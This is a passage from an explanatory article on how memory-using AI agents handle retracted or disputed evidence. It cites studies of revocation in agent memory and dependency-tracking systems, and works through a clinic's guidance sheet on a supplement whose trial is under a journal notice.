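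Current agents often lack even a basic way to stop using revoked facts. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems and found that none enforced revocation by default. The systems could mark a fact as revoked and still return it ahead of its replacement, and agents then acted on the revoked fact.

A conclusion is harder to update when the news doesn't mention it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated agents that publish items such as software libraries. A library passes verification only if everything it depends on also passes, but a security notice names only the component that failed. Agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had a failure further up the dependency chain, relying on stored records that had all been true when written. Similarly, a journal's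 retraction notice names the trial but not the clinic's sheet.

The researchers' system, Tether, stores the chain of support for each verdict. When any part of that chain fails, Tether marks the verdict as unsettled instead of false, which is the right response to an undercutter. The verdict counts as passing again only when all its support holds. This reduced unsafe publications to 0.3% and took 37% fewer checks than verifying everything each time. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

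Tether's success depends on recording the links when the agent reaches a verdict. When the agent learned about the dependencies in a separate session, the rate of unsafe publications rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. In those tests it wrongly published one of the 370 items with a complete chain of links, but 40 of the 81 with a link missing. The clinic's agent should therefore record the trial next to the sheet's entry when it writes that entry.

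Dependency links also keep the agent from withdrawing too much. *TRACE* (2026) treats a possible connection between two memories as a hypothesis to check, and a shared topic isn't enough to confirm it. Retracting the supplement trial should not affect the sheet's advice on exercise, even though both concern blood pressure. These methods don't change what a model learned in training, so an agent may need the retraction in its input whenever the supplement comes up.

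### The guidance sheet under both outcomes

Suppose that before the notice, the clinic printed a patient leaflet saying the supplement "may help". The agent has recorded that both the leaflet and the sheet's current entry depend on the trial.

| | Journal retracts the trial for unreliable data | Journal examines the raw data and clears the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Belief from this trial alone | 0.30 | 0.79 |
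| Belief if an independent trial also found a benefit | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sheet entry, with this trial alone | "Not recommended: the journal has retracted the main trial, and we have no other good evidence" | "Not yet recommended: one trial found a benefit, and the journal has confirmed its data" |
| Patient leaflet | Withdraw it and write to patients who received it | Keep it |
| Staff | Tell everyone who received the sheet | Tell everyone who saw the warning |

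With only one trial, belief stays below the clinic's 90% threshold however the dispute is settled, so the clinic doesn't recommend the supplement. The entries still need to differ, because a doctor who reads the second entry knows that one more good trial could change the advice. If the independent trial has already appeared, clearing the first trial raises belief to the threshold.

Real verdicts can be less clear than these. A retraction over a dispute about authorship gives little reason to think the data are unsound. If the editors drop the matter without seeing the raw data, the agent shouldn't raise r above its starting value of 0.8, which gives a belief of 0.66. If the notice disappears from the journal's website, the agent should treat the trial as still disputed until it finds out why.

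### Disputes that never end

The journal may never decide, so the agent needs a rule for how long a provisional discount lasts. The rule can set a review date, when the agent must look at the evidence again, or an expiry date, when the trial automatically regains its full weight unless somebody renews the discount.

Letting a notice expire would prevent it from counting against a sound trial forever, but the passing of time is weak evidence that a trial is sound. Suppose journals retract 40% of unreliable trials within four years of a notice, and never retract reliable ones. After four years without a retraction, r should rise from 0.5 to about 0.63, and belief in the supplement from 0.50 to 0.56. Restoring that belief to 0.66 would be too high. If the journal has stopped investigating, the lack of a retraction is not evidence that the trial is sound, and belief should stay at 0.50.

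Automatic expiry also rewards stalling, because if the discount lapses after two years, researchers with bad data only have to avoid answering the journal for that long. But if the discount never lapses, a rival company can keep a paper discounted indefinitely by making a vague complaint and never substantiating it.

The discount should therefore depend on who is causing the delay. If the critic won't supply the details needed to check the charge, the agent should reduce the discount. If the trial's researchers won't hand over their raw data, it should keep the discount and perhaps increase it. Suppose researchers refuse in 60% of cases when a disputed trial is unreliable and in 30% when it is reliable, perhaps because of patient confidentiality. A refusal should then lower r from 0.5 to 0.33 and belief from 0.50 to 0.43, so stalling would hurt the researchers rather than help them.

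A review date is the better default because the agent then checks the dispute again without assuming how it will end. Most of the retractions in Vaught and colleagues' study came within two years of the notice, so the agent might check every three months for the first two years and once a year after that. It should also check whenever a new trial appears or a journal retracts another paper by the same team.

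The agent should store the date and result of each check so that it doesn't repeat the check unnecessarily. In Tether, a newer version of a component triggers a recheck of everything built on the older one. A successful recheck doesn't clear the trigger, so the agent repeats the work every time it reads the record. An agent that treated a permanent notice this way would reopen the same dispute each time someone asked about the supplement.

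If the journal announces that it cannot resolve its concerns, the agent should keep the lower weight it gave the trial and stop treating it as provisional. It should also change the sheet's entry from "the journal is investigating" to "the journal could not confirm the data". It can then stop the regular checks and look again only if new evidence appears.
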